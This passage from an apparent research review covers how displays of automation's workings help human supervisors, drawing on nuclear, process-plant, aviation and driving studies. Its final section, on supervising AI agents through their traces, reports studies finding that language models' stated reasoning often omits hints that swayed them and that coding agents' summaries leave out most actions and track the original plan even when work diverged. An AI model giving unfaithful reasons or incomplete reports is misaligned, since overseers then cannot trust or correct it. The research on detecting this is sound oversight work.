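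Such a display should leave out the green outlines and the "better" and "poorer" labels, at least until the supervisor has seen the comparison, because they repeat the aid's conclusion. Leaving them out would probably make people slower to accept good advice, so the faster display from the 2024 experiment may be the better choice when an aid's mistakes do little harm. Time pressure, competing tasks or letting users choose what to see could also change which display is better.

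No experiment here tested this design. A fair test would compare it with the ordinary display of reasons and include enough wrong proposals to measure correct rejections reliably. Some of those proposals would be wrong for reasons that neither column shows, such as a flooded road that nobody has reported. On those missions the two columns would agree, and the supervisor might trust the wrong advice more as a result.

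## Intervening in a running process

A supervisor who accepts or rejects proposals at least knows when there is a decision to make. When automation acts without needing approval, the supervisor has to notice a problem, diagnose it and step in while the process keeps running. The fourth premise, that foresight leads to better interventions, is harder to satisfy here because a supervisor can know exactly what automation is about to do and still have no practical way to change it.

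### Directability

In a talk reprinted in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), the report of a Norwegian human factors meeting, Greg Jamieson contrasted visibility with directability, a supervisor's ability to redirect, limit or stop automation. Designers who see automation as an opaque machine try to make it visible, while those who see it as an isolated agent try to make it directable. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman studied what makes teams in nuclear plants effective and similarly concluded, in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (2015), that operators should be able to give automation input and direct its activities.

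An on-off switch gives very little directability, and using it can be dangerous. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot that is holding the wings level against a failing engine has to deal with the whole imbalance at once. With finer controls, a supervisor can change a target, cap how far a valve may open, or take back one task and leave the rest automatic. Jamieson suggested that operators might also control how autonomous an agent is, how fast it works and how it responds to errors. Slowing an agent down would give its supervisor more time to check each step.

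### The steps of an intervention

An intervention has five steps, and a supervisor can fail at any of them. In the example of the leaking tank, where a controller hides the leak by opening an inlet valve, the operator would need the following:

| Step | What the operator has to settle | What the display should show |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Is anything wrong? | The valve drifting from its usual position, and the time left before it is fully open |
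| Diagnose | Is the fault in the tank, the controller or a sensor? | Inflow beside outflow, and the demanded valve position beside the actual one |
| Choose | What could help, and is there time? | The options, how long each takes and how the controller would respond |
| Act | Which control will do it? | Who or what controls each valve, and how to take it over |
| Confirm | Has the automation complied, and is the leak under control? | The new mode, the valve's actual movement and the resulting flows |

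The controller can hold the level until minute 60. Suppose the operator needs 5 minutes to diagnose the leak and 3 to choose a remedy. A colleague then needs 20 minutes to walk to the leaking pipe and shut it off, and the operator needs 2 more to check that the flows match again. These steps take 30 minutes, so the operator must notice the drift by minute 30. An alarm at minute 50 would come 20 minutes too late.

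If the operator could shut off the pipe from the control room in one minute, the same steps would take 11 minutes, and the operator could notice the drift as late as minute 49. The remote control would add 19 minutes without any change to the display, while a better display that cut diagnosis from 5 minutes to 1 would add only 4. Without the remote control, an operator who noticed the drift at minute 45 could watch the projection count down but could not intervene in time.

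Operators of complex controllers have trouble with several of these steps. In a 2002 paper that Johnsen reprints, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues studied controllers that manage large sections of a refinery or similar plant. The existing displays spread tables of numbers over several pages and did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control.

Diagnosis is especially hard when every part of the automation appears to be working. Skraaning (2024) lists failures in which automation keeps operating toward its goal with no information about a fault in the process, hides the fault, or works against another automatic system. A light that shows only whether each controller is running could stay green through all of these. Skraaning planned to test operators one at a time on a simulated small reactor to find out how such failures affect them and what might help.

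Operators need confirmation that a correction has taken effect, because automation that is still running can undo it, as MCAS repeatedly did on Lion Air flight 610. A button that lights up when pressed shows only that the button works, so the operator also needs to see that the automation has changed mode and that the equipment has responded, for example that a valve has moved.

An operator can also make a mistake by interfering with automation that is working properly. Oxstrand and colleagues list this as one of seven ways in which people and automation fail together. If a customer has simply started drawing more water, the open valve is correct and the operator should leave it alone. Experiments that score only how quickly people intervene would not record this kind of mistake.

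### Experiments with nuclear operators

Gyrd Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Their paper, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reports three experiments. The crews had to keep track of both the plant and its automation, as they would at work.

The first two experiments dealt with component-level automation, which runs one part of a plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, define the main kinds:

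- An interlock prevents an action in a safety-critical situation.
- A controller regulates something such as temperature or pressure.
- A limitation keeps a value within its normal operating bounds.
- A protection does the same for a value that is critical to safety.
- An automatic program switches a group of components on or off in a set order.

In ordinary control rooms, much of this activity is hidden. Both experiments appear to confirm that crews do better when the displays make it visible.

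The third experiment, from 2009, involved agent-oriented automation, which carries out whole procedures. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 percent reactor power and did some basic monitoring for process deviations. The crew watched and helped when something failed. None of the operators was used to automation that actively controlled the whole plant.

This time, dedicated displays showed the information about automation. The system in Jamieson's talk appears to be the same one. Its overview used circles to show the agent's status and planned activities, with details of the current action and any alarms. A second display divided the start-up procedure into sectors so the crew could see how far the start-up had progressed.

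The crew could run the agent in manual or automatic mode. If the agent ran into a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state. In one example, it stopped because of trouble with the seal steam, which keeps air out of the turbine. An operator had to solve the problem and then press "Continue".

The dedicated displays did not produce the benefits seen in the first two experiments. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to work for component-level automation, but that designers should be cautious about extending it to agents.

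Jamieson's talk also compares working with the agent to working without it. Overall task performance was no different, but detection was worse with the agent. The displays increased trust in the automation, and operators said the displays gave a good overview and helped with prediction. Higher trust combined with worse detection is a problem in a control room because the crew is supposed to catch what the automation misses.

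The operators also wanted more ways to interact with the agent, and its strategy was unclear to them when it paused. In terms of the five steps, the pause made trouble easy to notice but gave the operators less help in choosing what to do next. "Continue" returned control to the agent without letting them change its plan.

### Why the third experiment went differently

Skraaning and colleagues interpret the 2009 experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. This is plausible because the displays were separate, so an operator reading the agent's plan was not looking at the pumps and pressures. Information about a controller, by contrast, can appear beside the equipment it controls. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also found that results varied with how far designers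 had integrated such information into the main task displays.

But both the automation and the screens differed. A controller that holds a pressure steady has one effect, which operators can see on one gauge, whereas a procedure agent acts on many systems in turn, and whether a step is right depends on the earlier steps. Even a well-placed display may not show at a glance whether a step is right, particularly to operators new to such agents.

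Crews working with the agent also had less reason to search for deviations themselves, because it did some of the monitoring and stopped when it found a problem. This could explain why detection was worse with an agent than without one in Jamieson's comparison, whatever the displays looked like. If crews were searching less, a better view of the agent would also have been less likely to improve their performance.

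Another analysis of the 2009 data suggests that such crews had not simply lost track of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning searched for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop, using performance scores, awareness scores, videos, interviews and a button that a process expert pressed when a crew seemed lost. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew had stayed in the loop. After experts examined the 17 closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the performance losses they had expected were absent. The crews may have missed individual deviations while still broadly understanding what the plant was doing.

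Experiments with licensed crews are usually small, and this one varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty as well as transparency, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. A small sample is a weaker explanation for the worse detection with the agent, because it makes a real effect harder to find but does not by itself push results in one direction.

The job and the separate screens seem the most likely causes, but the three experiments cannot separate their effects. To do that, researchers would have to give crews the same procedure agent and show its activities either on the plant displays or on separate ones. They could then repeat both conditions with the crew responsible for all the monitoring. Until someone does this, designers should not conclude that transparent agents are useless, but they have good reason not to give an agent its own screen and assume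 that the crew will keep watching the plant.

### When automation fails after working well

Experiments at Idaho National Laboratory show how automation affects the way people handle faults even when the plant remains fully visible. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports work with a simulated chemical plant that heated water, mixed it with an invented chemical and supplied two customers. Participants had to keep seven levels, temperatures and concentrations in range.

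Participants could work in four modes. In manual mode, they controlled every pump and valve. In intermediate mode, the automation suggested a remedy when a value was about to leave its range, showed how much time remained and waited for the participant to confirm. In adaptable mode, they could hand over any of four groups of tasks to the automation, with some limits on the combinations. In automatic mode, they only had to watch, but could take over any pump or valve by right-clicking on it.

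The first experiment gave 101 psychology students an hour each and found no difference between the intermediate and adaptable modes. Many students lost control of the plant and never regained it, so the result is weak evidence about trained operators.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had experience as process operators. Before the trials, each had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then worked in all four modes over four days and faced about 32 pump faults each. Sometimes the automation failed and needed a manual override, and sometimes a pump's flow began to fall without explicit warning.

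| Mode | Out of range in the minute before a routine change | Out of range in the minute after a fault | Safety shutdowns per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 s | 5.8 s | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 s | 7.0 s | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 s | 11.9 s | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 0.2 s | 16.7 s | 0.13 |

Automation kept the plant steadier in normal operation but made faults harder to handle. On average, automatic mode lost about as much time in range in the minute after a fault as it gained in two ordinary minutes, so it would keep the plant in range longer overall unless faults were very frequent. But faults led to shutdowns about twice as often as in manual mode, and a shutdown may be far worse than a few seconds out of range.

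Every mode displayed the same readings, so missing information about the plant cannot explain the difference. The researchers also froze the simulation and asked participants what was out of range at that moment. Participants averaged about 6.9 out of 7, and those in automatic mode did slightly better than those in manual mode, so they could evidently read the display when asked. The questions were rather easy, though, because often nothing was out of range.

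People in automatic mode also had to take a pump out of automatic before they could adjust it. Two clicks would not take 11 seconds, so most of the delay probably came from noticing the fault or deciding what to do. The experiment did not time the steps separately, so it can't tell a designer whether to work on the alarm, the diagnosis or the controls.

Intermediate mode worked almost as well as manual mode after faults. Its alerts helped by pointing to a problem, proposing a remedy and offering a button to carry it out. The mode also kept people busy with the process, which may have mattered just as much.

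Practice also had a large effect, cutting the average time out of range after a fault from 15.1 to 8.1 seconds over the four days, even though participants had trained for a day beforehand. This supports Bainbridge's point that operators need to keep using the skills they will need in a failure. Individual averages ranged from 2 to 35 seconds, and the report includes no statistical tests for the differences between modes, so their exact ranking is uncertain. The difference between manual and automatic is much clearer than the position of the two modes in between.

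The two experiments are evidence that a good view of the process does not make up for being out of practice or out of the habit of acting. Neither varied how much the display showed about the automation's reasoning, so whether a better view of the automation would have helped is still an open question.

### Handing tasks over in a cockpit

Some automation takes over tasks when it estimates that a person is overloaded and returns them when the load falls. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested how such a system should reassign tasks, and published the results in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report from November 2025. Control changed while the pilots were working, which put them in a position similar to that of someone responding to a failure, although no failure prompted these handoffs.

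Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation: watching for warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the system chose a task to automate. The automation performed slightly better than a beginner, scoring about 80 percent on most tasks.

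Each aviator spent ten minutes in each of four conditions, which combined voluntary or forced handoffs with a transparent or opaque display. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the system made the handoff and the aviator could not reverse it. The transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, while the opaque display had only the switches.

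The summary of the report comes down firmly against transparency. It says that the transparent display increased workload, worsened multitasking and system monitoring, and reduced comprehension and projection. It therefore recommends opaque displays by default. But the averages in the report do not support most of this:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
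|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Monitoring score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Communications score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Higher is better on every row except the last. With the transparent display, multitasking, monitoring and projection were better on average, comprehension was worse, and the aviators' workload ratings hardly differed. The researchers had reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and someone may have misread the reversed scores. A misreading would not explain the projection result, because the researchers did not reverse those scores.

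The differences between the displays were statistically significant for multitasking and monitoring, but not for pupil size, heart rate or either workload questionnaire. The main finding about workload therefore rests on two measures whose averages are in the opposite direction. Unless the table is wrong, the study is a weak reason for hiding the panel.

Because the panel also let aviators adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions, the transparent condition gave them more control over the system as well as more information. Either could have produced the better scores, so even a clear result would have been hard to interpret.

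The finding on handoffs is more convincing. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and communications scores were about 69 with voluntary handoffs and 44 with forced ones. Both differences were statistically strong. However, scores on questions about the immediate state of the displays were slightly higher with forced handoffs.

Part of the gain in comprehension may reflect memory. One question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and a person who has just switched the automation on or off can answer that more easily. Remembering this is still useful, because a pilot who knows which tasks are automated is less likely to neglect one that has returned to manual control.

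Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust, based largely on the finding that aviators spent less time looking at automated tasks. They spent 12 to 14 percent of their time looking at automated fuel management with voluntary handoffs and 18 to 33 percent with forced ones. Because this automation was far from perfect, looking at it less may not mean that their trust was well placed. It would take an experiment with real failures to tell whether the aviators who looked less were relying on the automation sensibly or had stopped supervising it.

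### Drivers who have to take over

When a car signals its driver to take over, the driver doesn't have to notice the problem but still has to work out its cause and decide whether to brake or steer. Continuous feedback about how well the automation is working could help the driver diagnose the problem sooner. It might also help the driver confirm who is in control, since a person who believes the car is still steering may let go of the wheel.

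Neither of the automated-driving experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* tested this. A proper test would make the automation fail, with and without warning, and measure when drivers look up, how soon they take control and whether they respond correctly. It would also count unnecessary takeovers, because a display that shows every moment of uncertainty could lead drivers to take control when the automation can handle the situation.

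The Army study suggests that drivers would understand a change of control better if they agreed to it first. But consent takes time, and a car that can no longer detect the lane cannot delay the handoff to get it. Vogl and colleagues cite Casner and Schooler's (2014) argument that forced handoffs can be a vital safety net when a person is incapacitated or slow to respond. If the driver does not respond, the car needs to take a safe action, such as slowing to a stop, and the driver needs to know in advance what that action will be.

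## How much to show

The fifth premise of the argument for transparency is that seeing automation's workings is worth the attention it takes. A driver who has ten seconds to take over from a failing car, for example, cannot spend six of them reading. This premise can be false even when the other four are true, as it seems to have been in Ephrath's study, where checking the computer added to the operators' work.

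### More to read or less to work out

There are good reasons to expect extra information to raise a supervisor's workload, and equally good reasons to expect it to lower it.

Showing more may increase workload because people have to read whatever the designer adds. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, note that showing operators the principles behind automation's analysis may help them judge when to rely on it but may also increase their workload. Extra items can also clutter the screen and make everything else on it slower to find.

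Showing more information could reduce a supervisor's workload, because a supervisor who lacks the information has to work it out. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* gives the example of unexpected events, when operators who can't understand what automation is doing face a sudden rise in workload that harms their decisions.

A rough calculation shows what decides between the two. Suppose an extra panel takes *r* seconds to read at each look and saves *s* seconds of investigation when the supervisor needs it, which happens on a share *p* of looks. The panel saves time overall if

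*p* × *s* > *r*.

A panel explaining the supply vehicle's choice of route might take 6 seconds to read and save a minute whenever the vehicle proposes a detour. It would then save time overall only if the vehicle was proposing a detour more than one in every ten times the supervisor read the panel. If the designers instead marked the flood and the detour on the map the supervisor already watches, reading the marks might take 1 second, and they would save time if more than one reading in sixty came during a proposal.

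A supervisor who checks six vehicles for 20 seconds each gets back to any one of them after 100 seconds. Adding a panel that takes 6 seconds to read for each vehicle extends that to 130 seconds. The delay is harmless on a quiet morning, but a minute saved during a flood could decide whether the water arrives on time. A panel that takes more time than it saves on average may therefore still be worth having if it saves time in emergencies. Supervisors will also learn to skip a panel that rarely changes, so they will spend less time on it but may miss an important change.

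### Where the information goes and what form it takes

In the nuclear simulator experiments on component-level automation, the designers showed automatic activity next to the components on the plant displays and added spoken reports. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the 2022 systematic review, records that operators rated the work as less complex with these additions than with ordinary displays. The experiments also included some dedicated screens for controllers and programs, so a separate screen is not harmful in itself.

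In the third experiment, operators reported the same workload with the procedure agent's separate displays as without them, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. People who are already working about as hard as they want to may make time for a new screen by looking less at an old one, so their sense of effort stays the same. Experimenters testing a display therefore have to measure what people stop doing, as workload ratings alone can miss it.

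The form of the information matters as well as its place. In the vehicle-selection study by Gegoff and colleagues, students who saw how the system had calculated its scores decided faster and reported a lower workload than those who saw only the final scores, presumably because the longer display left them fewer sums to do themselves. By contrast, the robot's explanation that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision" only gave people more to read.

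The value of the extra information may also depend on how often the automation is wrong. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis, tested the effect of showing raw data beside an automated forecast. The data helped most when the forecast was less reliable, though this was only a trend.

### Time pressure and competing tasks

If the main drawback of a fuller display is the reading it requires, it should do worst when people are in a hurry. Tatasciore and Loft tested this with the vehicle-selection task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants made each decision after either 25 or 12 seconds.

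With less time, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The more transparent display improved accuracy overall, as well as trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from having less time. Designers who have to halve a supervisor's decision time cannot expect an explanation to make up for it, though this result is not a reason to remove the explanation.

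Twelve seconds was not an extreme limit for this task. When students in the 2024 experiment could answer at any time within 25 seconds, their correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. The shorter limit probably affected mostly the harder missions. Designers cannot use an experiment with a 12-second limit to determine how much text someone could use with only three seconds to counter MCAS.

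*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory. Transparency did not offset the loss of accuracy when people also had to do a second task without automation. Doing two tasks is closer to real supervision, since few supervisors have only one thing to watch.

People also differ in how well they can use a fuller display. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), transparency improved accuracy only for participants with better attention control, the ability to stay on relevant information and ignore the rest. If results were averaged across a crew, a display that helped only half of them would look like a modest benefit for everyone.

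### Letting supervisors choose

One compromise is to let each supervisor decide how much to see. People would probably pay more attention to information they had asked for, and they could skip the reading on easy decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments in 2025, again with vehicle selection and with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. The computer set the display for 100 of them, half with low and half with high transparency, in a mixed order. For the other 50, the students looked at the mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a display. Some missions carried a larger financial penalty for a wrong choice.

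The students chose the fuller display on only 39 percent of missions, although it appeared at once and caused no significant clutter. Twelve of them never chose it and four always did. On average, the students rated the missions where they chose it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, against 3.9 for the others. The size of the penalty made no clear difference, as they chose the fuller display 40 percent of the time when the penalty was high and 37 percent when it was low.

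| Display | Hits | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, fixed | 88% | −0.30 |
| High transparency, fixed | 92% | −0.48 |
| Chosen by the student | 91% | −0.42 |

Letting the students choose the setting brought no gain over fixing it at high. Sensitivity and correct rejections did not differ among the three conditions. The students also rated their workload higher after missions on which they had to choose.

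But the fixed high display had not improved sensitivity either, so a good choice of display could not have helped much. Tatasciore and colleagues suspected that the six-second preview or the mixing of the two displays had weakened the high display's effect. In the second experiment, they dropped the preview and gave 88 new students one block of 50 missions with each arrangement. In the block with a choice, the low display appeared by default, and students could press a button to see the rest of the information.

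This time the students chose the fuller display on 43 percent of missions, and 21 of the 88 never chose it. Having a choice again did not improve accuracy over either fixed setting. Workload no longer differed clearly, and students trusted the aid more when they had a choice than when they had only the low display.

These results are a good reason to be wary of relying on users to choose how much they see, at least with novices. They do not show that the students chose badly, because students asked for the fuller display on harder missions, so their accuracy with and without it cannot be fairly compared.

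Choosing by difficulty also has a more basic problem. An aid can overlook the rain on an easy mission too, and a student who sees no reason to doubt the aid has no reason to press the button. Reminders may not solve this. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a 2025 experiment with the same kind of task, telling participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully did not improve their accuracy.

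Choice looked better in another comparison, a 2020 experiment by Vered and colleagues that Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Some participants asked for information as they needed it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Those who could ask did so on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster, trusted the system more and were about as accurate. Much of the difference between the two comparisons probably comes from what choice was compared with. People save a lot of time by skipping a compulsory sequence but very little by hiding a graph that would otherwise already be on the screen.

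In a related study, *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) found that operators did better when the experimenters assigned their level of automation than when they could choose it themselves. The researchers warn that operators may want a different level of control from the one they need. Choosing a level of automation is a different decision from choosing a display, so this finding makes the 2025 results less surprising but does not confirm them.

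### Everything, on demand or only exceptions

A strong advantage of showing everything is that the supervisor can see evidence of a problem without suspecting it first. This approach suits work with one automated system, a short list of relevant facts and enough time. It takes more of the supervisor's time as the number of systems grows, because each added line lengthens every check.

Showing details on demand keeps the screen clear but makes the supervisor responsible for asking for them. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* reports an evaluation of a task manager for unmanned vehicles that contained the essential information but made operators "drill down" to reach some of it. The designers responded by moving important task details to the top level without removing any functions, but they had not yet evaluated the new version. On-demand display is safest for information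 that people need only after they know something is wrong, such as the full list of sensor readings behind a fault.

Exception displays alert the operator to the automation only when something departs from the normal or expected course, so they demand almost no attention during routine work. For the leaking tank, the operator would see nothing new until the valve began to drift.

Showing only exceptions is difficult because someone has to define them in advance, and the automation has to recognise them when they occur. A failure light on MCAS might have stayed dark for this reason. A screen showing no exceptions is also ambiguous, like the captain's silence on the Air New England flight. It may mean that all is well or that the part that reports trouble has stopped working.

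None of the experiments described here compared all three approaches. The closest evidence for exception reports comes from the second nuclear experiment on component-level automation. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators rated their awareness higher when spoken feedback covered both what equipment had failed and why, but not when it covered only what had happened. This favours exception reports that give a cause, though the SART ratings may reflect only the operators' confidence.

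A sensible design would probably combine the three. The map could always show the supply vehicle's current plan, its margin before the deadline, and a small sign that it is still reporting. When the plan changes or the margin shrinks, the reason would appear beside the vehicle without a click. The sensor history could stay behind a button. This gives the supervisor something to notice before any alarm, and requires them to read the full details only when those are likely to be useful. The proposal draws on separate findings, and a designer would still have to test it with supervisors dividing their attention among several vehicles.

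### The 2022 review

Single experiments leave it unclear whether the benefits of transparency usually outweigh the drawbacks. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2000 and January 2021. To qualify, a study had to compare degrees of transparency in a safety-critical field and measure situation awareness, workload or performance. Of 1,575 papers, 17 qualified, nine of them from military research. The oldest was from 2014.

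They sorted the results by the participants' role:

| Role | Experiments | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | No change | Mostly more accurate; speed varied |
| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Mostly lower or unchanged; higher in one | Mostly better, but worse detection with the nuclear procedure agent |
| Only monitoring | 6 | Mixed | Hardly measured |

Only two of the 17 studies found an increase in workload. One was the experiment with the obstacle robot. The other tracked people's eyes as they monitored the robotic squad member and found that they looked at the display for longer stretches when it showed more information. This shows that they were processing more information, but not that they had too much to do.

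Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency shows promise, without adding workload, for people who respond to proposals or supervise. They found no clear relationship for people who only monitor. The first conclusion is a reasonable summary of the 17 studies but a weaker guide to real control rooms than it sounds.

Twelve of the experiments used students or other non-experts, four used professionals or ordinary drivers, and one did not report its participants' expertise. The samples ranged from 10 people to 176. A study of ten people that finds no increase in workload may have been too small to detect one, so adding up such findings cannot show that transparency adds no workload. The review also sorted results only by direction, so a large benefit counts the same as a barely detectable one. It did not calculate an average effect because the studies reported their statistics too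 unevenly.

### Two meta-analyses that disagree

A meta-analysis converts the results of several studies to a common scale and averages them. Two appeared in 2023, and their conclusions differ.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that adding or increasing transparency had clear benefits, with a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. By the usual convention, "large" means about 0.8 of a standard deviation and "medium" about 0.5. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation. The analysis covered both normal operation and responses to automation failures. Pharmer and colleagues, including Wickens, summarise these results in their collision-avoidance paper.

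In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, doctoral work at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi reached a more sceptical result. From ten studies, she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average "in the universe of comparable studies". She also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine-learning system that advised on when to maintain equipment. She found no evidence that showing the system's rationale improved how they relied on it or how well they did, though a modest benefit would be easy to miss with so few people.

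Several differences between the two analyses could account for the disagreement.

The most important difference between the meta-analyses may be how they treat variation between studies. A meta-analysis can fail to establish a benefit even when most of its studies are positive, and this failure doesn't show that there is no benefit. Suppose ten studies have an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.3. If the true effect is the same in all ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.21 to 0.59, which is a clear benefit. If the true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average is still 0.4, but the interval widens to between about −0.02 and 0.82, so the analyst can no longer rule out zero.

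These figures are invented. Rajabiyazdi's phrase about a universe of comparable studies fits the second kind of calculation, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. She also stressed variation in the abstract of a talk to TorCHI, a Toronto group for research on human-computer interaction, reporting "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle" and contradictory results even in similar contexts.

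The outcomes also differed. Sargent and colleagues separated accuracy from speed, while the ten-study analysis concerned task performance, a broader category that can mix measures moving in opposite directions. The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the aid is right. If a display makes people more willing to agree, they might accept four percentage points more of the good advice and reject four points less of the bad advice. With an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, overall accuracy would then rise by 2.4 points. With one that is right half the time, accuracy would not change. The rise in dependence that Sargent and colleagues found would therefore improve accuracy in experiments with reliable aids, whether or not people had become better at judging the advice.

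What counts as transparency also matters. Sargent and colleagues included raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about how an algorithm works. These are quite different interventions, and in the experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, instructions helped while confidence ratings did not. The average effect an analysis finds could easily depend on how many studies of each kind it includes. Rajabiyazdi's summary of her result gives neither her inclusion rules nor an average effect, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies.

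In the 2025 paper on self-chosen transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues avoid some of these problems by pooling six very similar vehicle-selection experiments from their laboratory, including the two new ones. Their method allows the true effect to vary between experiments. The fuller display improved hits, sensitivity and the speed of correct decisions, lowered reported workload and raised trust. It did not improve correct rejections, and it increased people's bias towards agreeing with the aid.

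This is the best evidence that extra information can lower workload, because the result held on average across several experiments and came with better decisions. However, the experiments all came from one laboratory and used one task. The explanation was always on the same screen as the decision, and in most of the experiments participants had nothing else to watch. The pooled result does not carry over to a control room where an operator has to turn away from the plant to read about the automation.

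The two 2023 conclusions are compatible if transparency helps on average but its effect varies widely. In the invented example with varying effects, about one new display in four would make performance worse, even if the true average effect were exactly 0.4. It is therefore sensible to test each new display with its intended users, at the speed and with the other tasks they will face, and to check what they miss elsewhere while reading it.

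## Supervising AI agents through their traces

An AI agent built on a language model, a program trained to produce text, writes much of what its supervisor sees, whereas a controller's screen shows values that engineers selected and sensors measured. The agent writes a plan before it starts, a commentary while it works and a summary at the end. This text and the list of actions the agent took make up its trace.

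An agent may work for hours, and its trace grows with every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed runs by teams of agents, left out seven traces longer than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". Ordinary prose of that length would take over two hours to read.

Most of a trace is also irrelevant to someone checking the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The runs averaged 12 steps, of which a user needed only about three to verify the answer. The rest were steps like loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts.

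The length of a trace mainly affects how much attention it takes to read. Traces also raise a new doubt about the second premise of the argument for transparency, that a display can show the relevant workings accurately. Unlike a gauge, which misleads when its sensor fails, a trace can mislead even when nothing is broken, because the text explaining an action may not reflect what caused it.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

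Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a way to check this by replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose an agent writes that it chose Ridge Road because the road is dry. If someone changes "dry" to "flooded" in its reasoning and the agent still proposes Ridge Road, dryness was not the real reason.

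Researchers can also slip a hint about the answer into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. These models are still more faithful than models without that training.

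These tests used questions with planted hints, so the figure may not apply to an agent doing a long job. If it does, a person checking whether an advert had swayed a shopping agent would usually find no sign of it in the agent's reasoning, even when it had.

Stated reasoning is more informative in some cases than others. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which the written steps influenced the answer more when a problem took more computation and when developers had tuned the model for reasoning. The paper also argues that training rewards models for giving reasons that satisfy human evaluators. If so, the plausibility of a stated reason is weak evidence that it is the true one.

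This makes an agent harder to check than the aid in the vehicle-selection experiments, whose mistakes were visible in its graphs. An agent's stated reasons may contain no mistakes and still have little to do with what it did.

### What the summary leaves out

The list of actions is more dependable than the reasons, because the software that runs the agent records each action as it happens. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such logs with what coding agents wrote about their own work, using 5,851 sessions of developers working on real projects, totaling about 356,000 actions.

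An agent's final report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions, or about six in an average session of around 65. The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The model recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

A summary should leave most things out, so these figures do not show that the reports were bad. More worryingly, reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer can't take a brief report as a sign that all went well.

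The reports also tended to resemble the original plan more closely the further the agent's actions departed from it. So reports are least useful for spotting large changes of plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often agents make false claims, using a language model to check claims against the log. They compared its verdicts with a human coder's on 99 claims. The model had accepted 66, and the human rejected 37 of those, so they drew no conclusion about the rate of false claims. This result is a reason for caution about using one AI system to verify another's report.

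### Interface patterns

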